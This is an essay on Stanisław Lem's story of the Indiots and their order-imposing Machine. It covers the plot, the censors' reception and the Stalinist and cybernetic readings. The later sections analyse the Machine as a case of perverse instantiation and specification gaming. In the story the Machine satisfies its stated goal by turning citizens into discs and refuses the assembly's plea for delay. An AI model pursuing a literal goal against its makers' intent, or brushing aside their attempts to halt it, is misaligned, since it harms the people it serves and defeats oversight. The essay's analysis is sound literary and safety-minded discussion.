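# Stanisław Lem's Indiots and the machine for perfect order

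## The story: what the Indiots asked for and what they got

"The Twenty-fourth Voyage" is a satirical short story by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem (1921–2006), first published in December 1953. A people called the Indiots give power to a machine so that it will bring absolute order to their planet. The machine turns them into identical shining discs and arranges them in patterns. The story satirized political targets in Poland at the time. Readers have also taken it as an early depiction of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls perverse instantiation, in which an artificial intelligence fulfils a goal as stated but defeats the intentions of those who set it. Whether that reading fits depends on exactly what the Indiots asked for, which short retellings tend to describe imprecisely.

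Lem's early novels, such as *Astronauci* ("The Astronauts", 1951), partly followed the conventions of socialist realism, the officially approved style. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Lem, Stanisław* contrasts them with a second strain in his work, "a black grotesque", which it finds in the stories about Ijon Tichy. Tichy is a space traveller who recounts his own adventures, and Lem.pl, the writer's official site, likens him to Baron Münchhausen, the teller of tall tales, and to Swift's Gulliver. The stories are called diaries, but Wołk (2017), in *Nie być Indiotą. O „Dziennikach gwiazdowych” Stanisława Lema*, points out that most of them aren't, because Tichy looks back on events from a distance, as in a memoir or a yarn. Wołk compares them with the philosophical tales of the Enlightenment, in which the hero's travels serve mainly to make readers reconsider their own affairs.

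In Polish, the story belongs to *Dzienniki gwiazdowe* ("The Star Diaries"), which was published in 1957 and which Lem kept expanding until 1971. In English, it is in *Memoirs of a Space Traveler* (1982), translated by Joel Stern and Maria Swiecicka-Ziemianek, and not in *The Star Diaries*, Michael Kandel's 1976 translation. *The New Yorker* had already published it in English, according to the library catalogue NC Cardinal. Lem's name for the people, "Indioci", is one letter away from the Polish word for "idiots". The English translation uses "Phools", which Telltale Books' *The Twenty-Fourth Journey of Ion Tichy* also lists as an alternative title for the story.

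### Discs and a survivor

Tichy sees a speck on his rocket's screen and polishes it for four hours before he realises that it is a planet and is getting bigger. Geometric figures cover its continents. After landing, he finds that they are made of long rows of discs, none more than half a metre across, hard and bright as if turned on a lathe. He flies on and finds three large, handsome cities, all deserted, with no trace of war or natural disaster.

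Towards midday Tichy comes to a plateau and a palace so brilliant that it looks carved from a single diamond. A few creatures are moving about at the foot of its marble stairs. They look fairly human, except that each has a mouth in the middle of its forehead and ten eyes strung along its cheeks like beads. They are so absorbed in their reflections in diamond mirrors on the bottom step that he has to shake one by the shoulder to get an answer. This Indiot sits down with him on the stones and tells him the history of the planet. Nearly everything the reader learns about the Machine comes from this one witness, who turns out at the end to think well of it.

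### A year of debate

The Indiots had always lived in three classes: a clergy who meditated on the Great Inda, their creator; notables who set the taxes, taught the laws and owned the factories; and workers who toiled in those factories. Inventors gradually lightened the work with machines, to everyone's satisfaction, until a brilliant constructor produced New Machines that ran without workers. The workers lost their jobs and wages, and starved in front of warehouses full of good, cheap food that they had no money to buy.

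Tichy interrupts to ask who got the profits. The Indiot replies that the owners did, naturally, since the factories were theirs. When Tichy asks whether it would have been enough to make the factories common property, the Indiot shuts all ten eyes in horror and listens to check whether any of the others has heard. He explains that the supreme law of the planet is the principle of free civic initiative, under which nobody may force or induce a citizen to do anything against his wishes, or even suggest it. The owners wished to keep their factories, so taking them away would have been the most monstrous violation of liberty. Tichy objects that the workers can hardly have gone hungry because they wanted to. The Indiot sighs and explains that the laws remained in force throughout, but they only give a citizen the freedom to do as he likes with his property and don't say where the property is to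 come from. He says the workers were as free as ever, but instead of being glad of it they died like flies.

Clergy and owners governed together through a high assembly, called the "Plenum Moronicum" in the English version, according to the publisher's description on Bookmate. The assembly debated the disaster for a year. One member, who had written a famous work on Indiot law, wanted to strip the constructor of his golden laurels and nine of his ten eyes. The clergy begged for mercy, and the assembly spent four months debating whether inventing the New Machines had been illegal. That dispute ended when a fire in the archives destroyed the minutes, because no member could remember which side he had been on. A commission then asked the owners to give up the New Machines voluntarily. They replied that the machines were quicker and cheaper than workers and that they very much wanted to keep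 them. A bill to pass part of the profits to the workers also failed, after the head of the clergy said that giving people the means to live would degrade their souls.

Meanwhile the goods burst the warehouse walls and spilled onto the ground, and hungry crowds shouted threats nearby. The clergy told the workers that hunger would raise their souls to unheard-of heights. When this did not help, armed guards kept the crowds back.

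### The commission

At this point the assembly sent for the constructor again. It told him that the workers had fallen into rebellious ideas and wanted to overthrow the country's splendid liberties, and that it lacked the means to put the rebellion down. Even the best Indiot, it said, wavers and is open to feeling, so no Indiot should decide so grave a matter. It therefore ordered him to build, within six months, a governing machine that was strictly logical, perfectly objective, and immune to sentiment and fear. The assembly would then hand the machine its power, which it said had grown too heavy for its tired shoulders.

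The constructor asks on what principle the Machine is to act. When he has his answer he remarks, quite rightly, that it deals mainly with how the Machine should behave, whereas he also needs to know what it is for. So the commission has distinct parts, given in this order:

- **The limits on its conduct.** The Machine must respect the principle of free civic initiative. It may not order citizens to do anything or forbid them anything. It may change the conditions of their existence, but only by making proposals, with a range of possibilities from which they can choose freely.
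- **The goal.** Chaos and disobedience to the laws are spreading. The Machine is to make the law supreme on the planet, and to introduce and make permanent a perfect and absolute order.
- **An afterthought.** As the constructor is leaving, one of the owners adds that the Machine should also work agreeably, and give people pleasant sensations that would satisfy even the most refined aesthetic taste.

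The constructor promises them a "Dobrowolny Upowszechniacz Porządku Absolutnego", roughly a Voluntary Universaliser of Absolute Order. The name states both the main condition, that it be voluntary, and the goal, absolute order. Its initials, which Wołk uses as an abbreviation, spell a vulgar Polish word for the backside.

The commission covers protection of property under the principle of free civic initiative, which had already defeated every plan to feed the workers at the owners' expense. It doesn't include feeding the workers or giving them work. Nor do the Indiots ask for harmony or an end to unemployment, as they do in some retellings. Unemployment caused the crisis, but the assembly complains only of the resulting disorder, and it is the Machine that later uses the word "harmony", to describe its own designs. Nobody asks for happiness. The owner's remark about pleasant sensations comes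 closest, but it is a request about how the Machine should work. Nobody thinks to say that there should still be Indiots at the end, presumably because it seemed too obvious.

### The Rainbow Palace

The head of the clergy blessed the finished Machine, a vast heap of steel cylinders, and the assembly gave it absolute power over the country. For a week it smoked and shook the ground. Then hatches opened, and small black automata waddled out like ducks and spread over the whole planet. They went to the warehouses, asked politely for goods and paid without complaint. They wore brocade, smoked tobacco and shed synthetic tears over the sad passages in books. Within a week they had emptied the warehouses. The owners were delighted with the constructor's work, but the workers got nothing out of it and grew angrier.

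Next the Machine gathered marble, alabaster, granite, rock crystal, copper, gold, silver and jasper and built the Rainbow Palace ("Tęczowy Dworzec" in Polish), the building Tichy is sitting in front of. Pilgrims came from everywhere to look at it. The Machine announced that on a certain day it would open the doors, and that any Indiot, whatever his rank, could go in if he wished and enjoy what awaited him. Although the assembly had asked for a range of possibilities to choose from, the Machine offered only one and did not say what it was.

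Crowds went into the palace for fifteen days. Orchestras played marches, and the automata carried round food and drink that never ran out, so the starving workers could finally eat while they queued. None of the millions who entered came out, and a few people wondered how the building could hold so many. When only a few hundred were left on the stairs, someone screamed that the palace was a trap. They all ran, and nobody stopped them. The next night, some workers crept up to the palace and saw the back wall open and a mass of shining discs fall out. The automata carried the discs into the fields and arranged them in patterns.

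The members of the assembly were still alive because they had not wanted to mix with the common people. They sent for the constructor, but his son came instead, rolling a large transparent disc that was his father. The son forbade them to insult his father's memory. He said his father had built the Machine strictly to their instructions and had known no better than they did what it would do. As proof, he pointed out that his father had been among the first to go into the palace.

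### The Machine defends itself

The assembly sang the national anthem to keep up its courage, then marched out to accuse the Machine of deceiving the Indiots and breaking their laws. The Machine stopped its engines and answered that they had appointed it as their ruler and that it found their muddled thinking irritating. It complained that they had asked for order and then got in the way of it, that the palace had stood empty for three days, and that the work was falling behind.

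The Indiots asked what order the Machine meant. It told them to look at themselves. Their limbs stuck out in all directions, and some of them were tall, some short, some fat and some thin. They moved about chaotically, stopped to stare at flowers and clouds, and wandered in the woods for no reason, without a trace of mathematical harmony. The Machine said it was changing their feeble bodies into firm, beautiful, lasting shapes and arranging these into regular designs that were pleasant to look at. Fewer and fewer Indiots were left to see the designs, but making them pleasant to look at seems to be the Machine's answer to the owner's afterthought.

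When accused of killing the Indiots in defiance of their laws, the machine replied that it respected their laws and liberties entirely. It said that it had used no force, that anyone who did not want to enter the palace had stayed outside, and that those who entered had done so on their own private initiative. It guaranteed that they would last for centuries in their new form.

The members of the assembly talked this over in whispers and agreed that no law had been broken and that things were not as bad as they had looked. They would never have committed such a crime themselves, they reasoned, but the Machine was responsible, and it had swallowed the masses of workers, who had been capable of anything. The survivors of the better classes could now live in peace as long as they kept away from the palace, so for a moment the assembly was content with what the Machine it had ordered had done.

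They were already leaving when the Machine spoke again. It said that it had to finish its task, but that it would not persuade or urge anyone. Anyone who wanted a neighbour, brother, acquaintance or other fellow creature to rise to the level of "Circular Order" ("Kolisty Ład" in the Polish, quoted by Wołk) only had to call the black automata, and they would take the person he named to the palace. The head of the clergy, his voice shaking, asked for a delay of seventy years to discover the will of the Great Inda. The Machine refused. It had a detailed plan for the period after the last Indiot's transformation, an existence in full harmony, which it supposed would please this Inda as well. It asked whether they could perhaps bring him to the palace too.

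Everyone went home and thought about who might hold a grudge against him. The only way to be safe was to call the automata first. By nightfall people were shouting for them from their windows, children handing over their parents and grandparents their grandchildren, and in a single night the population fell from thousands to the handful Tichy has met. Those who had entered with the crowds had at least walked in by themselves, but now the caller chose, and the automata took away someone who had chosen nothing. The Machine could still maintain that it had given no citizen an order, but taking people away at someone else's call is much harder to reconcile with the older law that nobody may be forced to do anything.

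At noon the next day the Machine told them to curb their zeal. It had used up its stock of designs and needed time to think of new ones, so it was closing the palace for a while. The Indiot says that was two days ago and they are still waiting.

Tichy, horrified, asks why they never rebelled against the monster forcing them. The Indiot jumps up, furious at the insult. He says the Machine respects free initiative and has done the nation great service, because there can be no injustice where the law proclaims the highest liberty. He is still talking when the jasper door grinds open and all the survivors run up the stairs. Tichy calls after him, but the Indiot waves a hand, shouts that he has no time, and disappears inside. Soon afterwards a row of discs drops out at the back, and the automata roll them to a nearby meadow to complete an unfinished figure.

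The Machine then invites Tichy in. He answers that he is not an Indiot, runs for his rocket and takes off at full speed. Wołk notes that in the 1953 version Tichy escapes without answering the Machine, thinking only that it is none of his business, since he is not an Indiot.

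## What the satire was aimed at

On its surface the story is about capitalism, with workers starving beside full warehouses because the factories belong to somebody else. Tichy suggests common ownership, which the Polish state had already introduced. A party newspaper could have printed almost everything in the story up to the point where the assembly orders its Machine.

The censors read the whole story as a satire of capitalism. It first appeared in book form in 1954, in *Sezam i inne opowiadania* ("Sesame and Other Stories"), a collection that had to pass the state censorship office. Kamila Budrowska, who has studied the office's archive, prints its three reviews of the collection in *Stanisław Lem as a writer for young readers*. In a review dated 5 March 1954, a censor named Burczyn describes an allegory of the capitalist system set on a planet where machines rule without mercy, "above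 all consuming the working people while turning them into schemata". Burczyn gives no title, but this is evidently the story of the Indiots. The third reviewer, writing two months later, thought that Lem's main goal in the book was to criticise capitalist society, above all in the USA.

All three reviews were positive. Wołk writes that the censors had no reservations, which is slightly too strong, because Figlewska, the other reviewer of 5 March, asked for one change on page 135. She didn't write down what it was, so we can't tell whether it concerned the Indiots. The third reviewer also complained that some scientists in another story bowed down to Western science. The reviewers were looking for political faults and reported none in the Indiots.

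Lem's later choices suggest that he saw more in the Indiots story than an attack on America. He refused to reprint *Sezam* after the mid-1950s. According to Gajewska's *Parodie, pastisze i recykling w prozie Stanisława Lema* (2014), this was because he found it didactic, weak and too entangled in socialist realism. He made an exception for the Tichy stories. In 1961 he dropped one of these, the Twenty-sixth Voyage, probably because of what Wołk calls its primitive anti-Americanism, but he kept the Indiots story.

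### Order, informers and a palace

Wołk argues that the story contains recognizable allusions to Stalinism. In his reading, the promise of perfect order echoes communist propaganda, as does the Machine's plan to remake its subjects, which recalls the "new man" the communists meant to create. The Machine also invites the Indiots to have their neighbours and brothers taken to the Rainbow Palace, and Wołk connects this scene with the terror of the period and the authorities' encouragement of informers.

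He identifies the Rainbow Palace with the Palace of Culture and Science, the Soviet-built skyscraper then going up in central Warsaw. His evidence is the Machine's stockpile of marble, granite, gold and jasper, and the building's name. Lem called it a "dworzec" instead of a "pałac", the usual Polish word for a palace. In modern Polish "dworzec" normally means a railway station, but it sounds like "dvorets", the Russian for "palace" and the first word of the skyscraper's Russian name. Lem was certainly thinking about the building in these years. Gajewska notes that the opening story of *Sezam* has it standing complete in a rebuilt Warsaw, although the builders didn't finish it until July 1955.

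The informers are weaker evidence of the satire's target than they seem, because America had informers too. *Sezam* also contains "Electronic Subversive Ideas Detector", a story about the loyalty investigations of the McCarthy years, in which scientists at a banquet talk about colleagues ruined by anonymous accusations. Its hero, Professor Coleman, has developed a machine that can ask a suspect 3,265 questions. He gets drunk, wakes up in prison and hears the machine begin to interrogate him. His fate is much like that of the constructor whom the Indiots' Machine turned into a disc. A censor could read the denunciations in either story as an American vice.

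Gajewska thinks that this was the point of the American setting. In her view, Lem followed the conventions of anti-imperialist fiction so exactly that they turned into parody, and his criticism of American power became criticism of Soviet power as well. She notes that Coleman addresses his audience as "gentlemen" as tiresomely often as speakers at party meetings said "comrades". Lem admitted to a similar trick in a later novel, *Memoirs Found in a Bathtub* (1961). Mojsak (2015), in *W labiryncie*, quotes him as saying that he had pretended it was an anti-imperialist satire, and that he only had to add a preface placing the action in the Pentagon. This shows that he knew how to disguise a satire in this way, but it doesn't prove that he was doing so in 1953.

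A better clue is in the mock preface that Lem wrote for the Tichy stories in *Sezam*. It ranks Tichy with Münchhausen, Gulliver, Rabelais's Maître Alcofribas and Pavel Maslobojnikov, a name that Lem scholars had not commented on. Wołk, following up a discovery by a reader on a Lem internet forum, explains that Maslobojnikov is one of the fictional chroniclers in *The History of a Town* (1870), Mikhail Saltykov-Shchedrin's satire on Russian government. One of the novel's governors has a mechanism in his head instead of a brain. The communist authorities approved of the book as progressive criticism of the tsars, and a Polish translation came out in 1953, but its mockery applies to any tyranny. Wołk reads the name as a hint that readers were free to look for political allusions in Tichy's travels.

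Wołk also finds meaning in the dates, though they are weaker evidence. The weekly *Życie Literackie* ("Literary Life") first printed the story in its issue of 27 December 1953 to 3 January 1954, as Tichy's Twenty-third Voyage. Wołk suggests that the last digit stood for the year and hinted that the story was topical. The digit matched again when the story became the Twenty-fourth Voyage in the 1954 book *Sezam*, but the book numbers its voyages from 22 to 26, so one of them was bound to match. The publisher sent *Sezam* to the typesetter on 19 March 1954, only a fortnight after the first two censors had reviewed it. That explains the date well enough, though Wołk points out that it was also almost exactly a year after Stalin's funeral. More importantly, Stalin had been dead for nine months when the magazine printed the story. Gajewska counts *Sezam* among the first signs of the "thaw", the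 loosening of controls on Polish culture that followed his death.

Lem changed almost nothing except the ending between the magazine and book versions. He cut Tichy's remark that the matter was none of his business and had him answer the Machine aloud, so that Tichy, who was indifferent in the magazine version, refuses in the book. Wołk leaves his readers to guess what people in Poland in 1954 thought when they read that Tichy was not an Indiot.

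The Machine's rude initials, D.U.P.A., are harder to use as evidence of the satire's target, because the joke ridicules the promise of absolute order, whoever makes it. Wołk includes the initials in a quotation without comment, and none of the passages that Budrowska prints from the censors' reviews mentions the joke.

Wołk finds the censors' lack of insight astonishing, but they may have noticed more than they wrote down. Mojsak concludes from the censorship office's files that veiled criticism of the system often got through because the censors judged it too obscure or too general to do harm. He also quotes Budrowska's finding that they recognised writers' devices surprisingly often and tolerated them. They could also be strict. In June 1956 the Kraków branch read another of Tichy's adventures, the Thirteenth Voyage, as a probable allegory of conditions in Poland under Stalin and perhaps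 still in 1956. It proposed to hold the story back until head office decided, but *Życie Literackie* printed it that September. By then people were discussing the Stalin years much more openly, so this case can't show whether the reviewers of 1954 missed the satire or tolerated it.

The 1976 Polish edition left out the Twelfth and Twenty-fourth Voyages. The cause is uncertain, but it probably wasn't censorship. A note signed by Professor Tarantoga, the fictional editor of Tichy's papers, blamed a nickel-manganese meteorite that had smashed the type during the breakfast break. Wołk doubts that the censors were responsible, because they didn't let authors allude to censorship at that time and because the edition also omitted the politically harmless *Memoirs of Ijon Tichy*. Even so, he has the impression that Lem was blaming somebody, perhaps an official or the publisher. Later editions restored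 the Twenty-fourth Voyage.

### A system followed to its end

The two political readings draw mostly on different parts of the story. The idle workers and the untouchable factories appear before the Indiots commission the Machine, whereas the allusions that Wołk lists begin with the commission and continue through the Machine's rule. In both parts, a principle is followed wherever it leads. The assembly accepts everything that follows from free civic initiative, including mass starvation, and the Machine does the same with absolute order. By the end, the Indiots judge the Machine by their own principle and can find nothing wrong with it.

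A third reading makes this habit the real target. Wołk takes this reading from an earlier book by Mojsak on the grotesque in Polish fiction, which discusses Lem alongside the playwright Sławomir Mrożek and the philosopher Leszek Kołakowski. Mojsak describes their work as a rational criticism of rationalism. He thinks it came from living inside a perfectly consistent, closed system that carried its own premises to the point of caricature. On this view, reason is endangered by its own drive for consistency, which shuts out every other side of reality. Mojsak is writing about the years after October 1956, the height of Poland's political thaw. The Indiots date from nearly three years earlier, but his description fits them closely. The Machine objects to people who stop to look at clouds because its design has no place for such behaviour.

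In *Stanislaw Lem, Rationalist and Visionary* (1977), the critic Jerzy Jarzębski classed the fate of the Indiots among Lem's "gorgeous political satires", but added that Lem was parodying ways of thinking as well as ways of speaking. In an abstract printed in *Article Abstracts on Stanislaw Lem* (1986), he named "the presumptuousness of the intellect" as the common theme of all the Star Diaries.

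Lem returned to the idea of peace through sameness in the Thirteenth Voyage, the story that worried the Kraków censors. The inhabitants of the planet Panta have abolished conflict by making themselves biologically uniform and exchanging places in society, so that a person is only the post he currently fills. This used to cause trouble when the post of father fell to a woman on the day she gave birth, so the Pantans passed a law that fathers can bear children. They have also removed death from their shared picture of the world. Their theorists maintain that the system satisfies the deepest needs of every rational being, namely certainty, change and immortality. The police have little to do except remove strangers, whose differences might spoil the order.

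Panta is gentler than the Rainbow Palace, since its people go on living. But in both places somebody ends disorder by removing whatever distinguishes one individual from another, and most of the population goes along with it. Wołk warns against reading the Thirteenth Voyage as a simple map of the Cold War. Panta's neighbour Pinta, where the police punish anyone who doubts that the inhabitants are becoming fish, resembles a communist state, but Panta looks much less like a Western democracy. Wołk sees in Panta the wish to escape from freedom, from having to choose and answer for the choice. The members of the Indiots' assembly have the same wish when they complain that power has grown too heavy for their shoulders.

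### The machine to govern

Others had imagined governing machines before Lem. In 1948 the American mathematician Norbert Wiener published *Cybernetics*, which founded a new science of control and communication in animals and machines. He took its name from the Greek for "helmsman", which shares its root with "governor" (Majewski 2018, *Between an Animal and a Machine*). On 28 December that year *Le Monde* carried an article on the new science by Dominique Dubarle, a French religious scholar and philosopher trained in mathematical logic (Futuribles, *DUBARLE Dominique*). Its title asked whether cybernetics was leading towards a machine to govern. Dubarle had in mind machines that could run human societies more efficiently than the people in them, according to Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal*, which reprints the article. In a sentence used as an epigraph to *The Cybernetic Hypothesis*,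 he pictured such a machine making up for the inadequacy of ordinary politicians and institutions, "for better or worse, who knows?" The Indiots' assembly gives a similar reason for wanting a machine: even the best Indiot wavers. Wiener took up Dubarle's idea in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), his book on cybernetics and society for general readers.

Cybernetics was suspect in Poland at the time. Majewski quotes a 1955 philosophical dictionary that calls it "a reactionary pseudoscience", and he dates the field's rehabilitation to 1956. In 1954 a Polish philosophical journal published a set of dialogues between a supporter of cybernetics and a Marxist critic, and by the end the supporter calls himself an ex-follower. Henryk Greniewski, who wrote the dialogues with two other men, later became Poland's best-known populariser of cybernetics. This climate may help explain why the Indiots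 gave the censors so little trouble. To anyone who saw cybernetics as a bourgeois delusion, a story in which factory owners order a thinking machine and it destroys them would have been politically sound.

Lem knew cybernetics well. He belonged to a seminar for research assistants in Kraków run by Mieczysław Choynowski, who wrote to institutes in Canada and the United States asking for books. Lem later recalled learning English from Wiener's *Cybernetics*, which he worked through with a dictionary, like Champollion deciphering hieroglyphs. His novel *Obłok Magellana* ("The Magellan Nebula") began to appear as a magazine serial in the same winter as the Indiots. His publisher's reviewers accused him of smuggling cybernetics into it under the invented name "mechaneuristics". Gajewska finds the same ideas in the title story of *Sezam*, where a scientist compares a giant calculating machine to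 the nervous system of animals but avoids comparing it to the human brain, as the censors required.

Lem had probably read *Cybernetics* when he invented the Machine. It is unknown whether he had also seen Dubarle's article or *The Human Use of Human Beings*, which came out in Polish only in 1960. The resemblance between the two governing machines doesn't show that he had, because anyone who had read about automatic control and lived under a planned economy could have come up with the idea independently.

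Lem did later apply cybernetics directly to politics. In *Dialogi* ("Dialogues", 1957), as Jarzębski explains, he treats society as a system through which information flows, and argues that blocking the flow seriously disturbs it. He meant this partly as a contribution to the debate about the defects of socialism that began after October 1956. The Indiots' arrangement with their Machine would do badly by this standard, because once the assembly has handed over its power, its members can march out and complain, but nothing they say changes what the Machine is doing.

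## Is the Machine a case of perverse instantiation?

Bostrom introduced the term "perverse instantiation" in *Superintelligence* (2014). It occurs when a machine far more intelligent than people satisfies the criteria of its goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who set it. In his example, the makers tell the machine to make them smile, and it paralyses their facial muscles into permanent grins. If they forbid it to touch the muscles, it can stimulate the part of the brain that controls those muscles. If they ask it to make them happy instead, it can put electrodes in their pleasure centres.

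*Superintelligence 12*, a summary of this part of the book for an online reading group, traces the idea back to genies and King Midas. One of the group's readers adds that a genie usually twists the wish on purpose, to prove a point about rash wishing. Bostrom's machine has no such motive. It pursues its goal, and the damage to everything its makers forgot to mention is a side effect.

### The definition in symbols

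Let U(a) be the value of an action a to the people who set the goal, and V(a) its score on the goal as they stated it. Let C be the set of actions that the machine is able to take and that its conditions allow. The machine then picks the action b for which

b = arg max V(a), over all a in C.

This rule doesn't include U. In a perverse instantiation, V(b) is as high as anyone could have asked for, but U(b) is among the lowest values that U takes in C. The makers would often have been better off leaving the machine off.

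For this to happen, V only has to leave something out. The computer scientist Stuart Russell explained why in an online comment that one of the group's readers mentions. If a goal depends on only some of the things a system can change, the system will often push the rest to extreme values, and people may care a lot about one of those. The number of living Indiots is one such quantity, since the commission doesn't mention it.

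The invented numbers below show how the choice might look on the Indiots' planet, with order and value each scored out of 100.

| What the Machine could do | Order (V) | Does it force anyone? | Value to the Indiots (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave things as they are | 10 | No | 20 |
| Buy food from the warehouses and give it to the workers | 50 | No | 75 |
| Make the factories common property | 60 | Yes, the owners | 90 |
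| Turn everyone into discs | 100 | No, they walk in | 0 |

Common property would be best for the Indiots, but it would violate the condition that nobody may be forced, because the owners want to keep their factories. Turning people into discs meets this condition because they enter the palace voluntarily. Of the three permitted actions, it scores highest on order and lowest on everything the Indiots value. The lowest score is zero, which assumes that the discs are dead, as Wołk believes, though the Machine promises only that they will last.

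The Machine could easily have fed the workers, since its automata emptied the warehouses. In the Spanish translation, *Diarios de las estrellas* (1979), the Indiot adds that the automata ran on electricity and got no benefit from the delicacies they ate, although the manufacturers did.

In the first three rows, more order goes with a better life. Anyone judging by ordinary policies would therefore think order a reasonable proxy for what the Indiots value, which makes the commission less stupid than it looks. The pattern fails only at the top of the scale, which no Indiot government had ever reached.

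The exact numbers don't matter much, since the Machine chooses the discs as long as no other permitted action produces more order. A different commission could have changed the result. If the Machine had maximised V + wU, where w is the weight it gives to what the Indiots value, the discs would still score 100, but feeding the workers would score 50 + 75w, which is higher when w is above two thirds. To commission this, however, the Indiots would first have had to specify U, which they had not done.

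A ban on killing would have been much easier to write, and it would have been enough with only these four options. A real machine would have many more. Putting every Indiot to sleep in straight rows, for example, might score 95 for order without killing anyone. Bostrom's machine makes the same move when it goes from the facial muscles to the brain.

### Testing the story

The story is a true case of perverse instantiation if five things hold: the Indiots wanted order for the sake of their lives, the commission left out this purpose, the Machine chose its means based on the commission alone, it had the power to carry them out, and nobody stopped it. Each of these is open to an objection.

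The assembly commissioned the Machine because it was troubled by a hungry crowd, not necessarily because it wanted an order in which all the Indiots could go on living. It had already failed to adopt any remedy that required a sacrifice from the owners. After fifteen days of the Rainbow Palace, the crowd had gone and the owners still had their factories, which is roughly what the assembly wanted. The formula has a single U, but the planet had at least two, since a result worth nothing to the workers might have been worth 80 to their rulers.

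Even so, the rulers had not asked for this, and they accepted it only because somebody else had done it and they were still alive. By their own standards, it became a disaster only when the Machine announced that it meant to do the same to them.

The commission never states that the Indiots must survive, but it hints that they expected to. It mentions the conditions of their existence, citizens who choose between possibilities, and people who feel pleasant sensations, whereas discs neither choose nor feel. One could argue that the Machine disobeyed its commission, which would make this an ordinary malfunction. The best evidence is that the Machine made one offer instead of a range, and that on the night of the denunciations its automata took people who had chosen nothing.

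In the formula's terms, the dispute is about whether the discs belong in C. A fair-minded judge would probably say that they don't, but the assembly said that they did, which was consistent with a law under which starving workers counted as free. The Machine gave the principle of free civic initiative about as little substance as the people who wrote it did.

The Machine's motives are harder to settle. By "order" the assembly meant that people should obey the law, but the Machine arranged them geometrically. It objected to limbs that stuck out and to people who looked at clouds, which suggests it had tastes of its own. If it simply liked patterns, the commission gave it an excuse, and the fault lay in motives the constructor had accidentally built into it rather than in the commission's wording.

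The Machine's inconsistency about delay supports this suspicion. It complains of delay when the palace stands empty, yet it later closes the palace itself because it has run out of designs. A machine that cared only about order could have repeated an old design and finished sooner. But one of the owners had asked for results that would satisfy the most refined taste, and someone with such taste might well tire of repetition. The wording can explain everything the Machine does, but so can a private love of patterns. The only evidence is what the Machine told the assembly, which Tichy learns from a single admirer.

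The Machine was powerful enough to rule the whole country and remake living bodies, but its method depended on the Indiots' help. It didn't chase the people who ran from the stairs, and it collected most of the better classes only because their relatives and neighbours called the automata. Bostrom's machine needs no such help from the people whose faces it paralyses.

Nobody stopped the Machine, and nobody tried very hard to. *Superintelligence 12* lists the lack of a second try as a feature of what Bostrom calls malignant failures, those that end in human extinction. The Indiots had several more tries. The Machine stopped its engines to answer the assembly's complaint, and the assembly decided that no law had been broken. When the Machine then announced that it would finish the job, the members asked only for a delay, then hid in their houses. The Machine later shut the palace for two days,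 which the survivors spent looking at themselves in the diamond mirrors. After the assembly's first protest, no one ordered the Machine to stop, though it might have refused, since it had said that it would not rest until it finished.

Misspecification explains the night of the denunciations least well. An Indiot had reason to call the automata first only if he expected his neighbour to call. If all of them had stayed quiet, the Machine would have had no one to collect. They denounced each other out of distrust, which better wording about order would not have removed. This failure is political, and it fits the reading in which Lem was writing about informers.

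On balance, the Machine is a case of perverse instantiation. It produces the absolute order that the assembly asked for, but in a form that nobody there had imagined or would have chosen. The main doubt is whether it kept to its conditions, and the Indiots' own ruling supports the view that it did. But the badly worded goal is only part of the explanation, because the Indiots also did much to help the Machine.

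### Failures that look similar

Specification gaming means scoring well on a task's stated measure without doing the task as intended. The discs fit this definition too, so the two terms overlap, but perverse instantiation achieves the stated goal and specification gaming need not. Suppose the assembly had judged the Machine by the number of riots its guards reported. The Machine could have brought that number to zero by dismissing the guards, leaving the planet as disorderly as before. That would be specification gaming without perverse instantiation. In the story the planet does become orderly, and Tichy can see the patterns from his rocket.

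A machine can also go wrong by stimulating its own reward signal, which is called wireheading. A wireheading Machine would have set its internal measure of success to the maximum and ignored the Indiots. *Superintelligence 12* treats this as perverse instantiation of a particular goal, because a machine told to maximise a signal can do so most directly by seizing it. Lem's Machine shows no sign of this. It sends automata into the meadows to complete unfinished figures, which would be wasted effort if its only goal were a high signal. The Indiots might have been better off with a wireheading machine, at least until it decided that they threatened its signal.

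The closest rival to perverse instantiation is faithful service to a bad ruler. One reading group member calls it "design by fools", where the AI does what its makers ask but they ask for something plainly harmful. The first fifteen days would have been faithful service if the assembly had told the Machine to get rid of the unemployed. The assembly gave no such instruction, although it was content with the result. We can test for perverse instantiation by asking whether the people giving the orders would have accepted the outcome if they had seen it in advance. The answer is uncomfortably close to yes for the workers' disappearance, but clearly no for their own.

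The same reader describes another failure, in which part of a request is impossible, so the AI carries out only the rest and the result is badly lopsided. The Machine doesn't fail this way, although the Indiots demand both complete freedom and perfect order. These demands seem to conflict, because people who are free to wander in the woods will sooner or later spoil the pattern. The Machine drops neither demand. It uses the Indiots' freedom once, to get them through the door, and afterwards nobody is left whose freedom could disturb the order.

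### Happiness as the target

The Indiots might seem to have erred by asking for order instead of happiness. Lem explored a request for happiness in "Kobyszczę" (1971), one of his tales of Trurl and Klapaucius, two robot constructors who can build almost anything. Michael Kandel's English translation appeared as *In Hot Pursuit of Happiness* (1973).

At the beginning of *In Hot Pursuit of Happiness*, Trurl complains that all their work on other people's lives has never produced "a state of Absolute Happiness". The Indiots' assembly applied the same adjective to order, and in both cases it removes any point at which a machine could reasonably stop. Klapaucius replies that no machinery can create happiness, and reminds Trurl of what happened to Bonhomius, a hermit who tried to make the whole universe happy with a drug called Altruizine.

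Lem had told that story in 1965. The philosopher Bernd Gräfrath (2003), in *Futurologie und Pessimismus*, discusses it while arguing that Lem's outlook is close to Schopenhauer's pessimism. Altruizine transmits one person's feelings to everyone within four hundred paces, and is supposed to guarantee brotherhood and sympathy. Once it gets into the drinking water, six ruffians hold down an old man and pull out his teeth one by one until they find the rotten one that has been hurting them all. A weeping crowd that has failed to console a shoemaker's widow and can't bear her grief throws stones at her and drives her out of town, because removing her stops their pain faster than kindness would.

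In the same tale, Klapaucius questions a machine from a civilisation that has reached the highest possible level of development. The machine reports that the civilisation's members made 64,513 attempts to make others happy, and all of them failed. It suspects that people's characters would have to be changed first. But this is dismissed in the tale as psychic murder because, as Gräfrath explains, it would replace those people with other beings. This objection doesn't stop the Indiots' Machine, which finds people who don't fit its idea of order and changes them until they do.

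To avoid the problem, Trurl plans to build entirely new beings, programmed with the single function of being happy. The title "Kobyszczę" is a contraction of the Polish for a happy contemplator of existence, a device that goes into raptures over whatever it looks at. Trurl defines a unit of happiness as the relief of taking a nail out of one's boot after walking exactly four miles on it. *Measure Happiness*, a paper on Lem's definition, connects it with his practice of translating philosophical and theological questions into mathematical and scientific language, and looks for the limits of that method.

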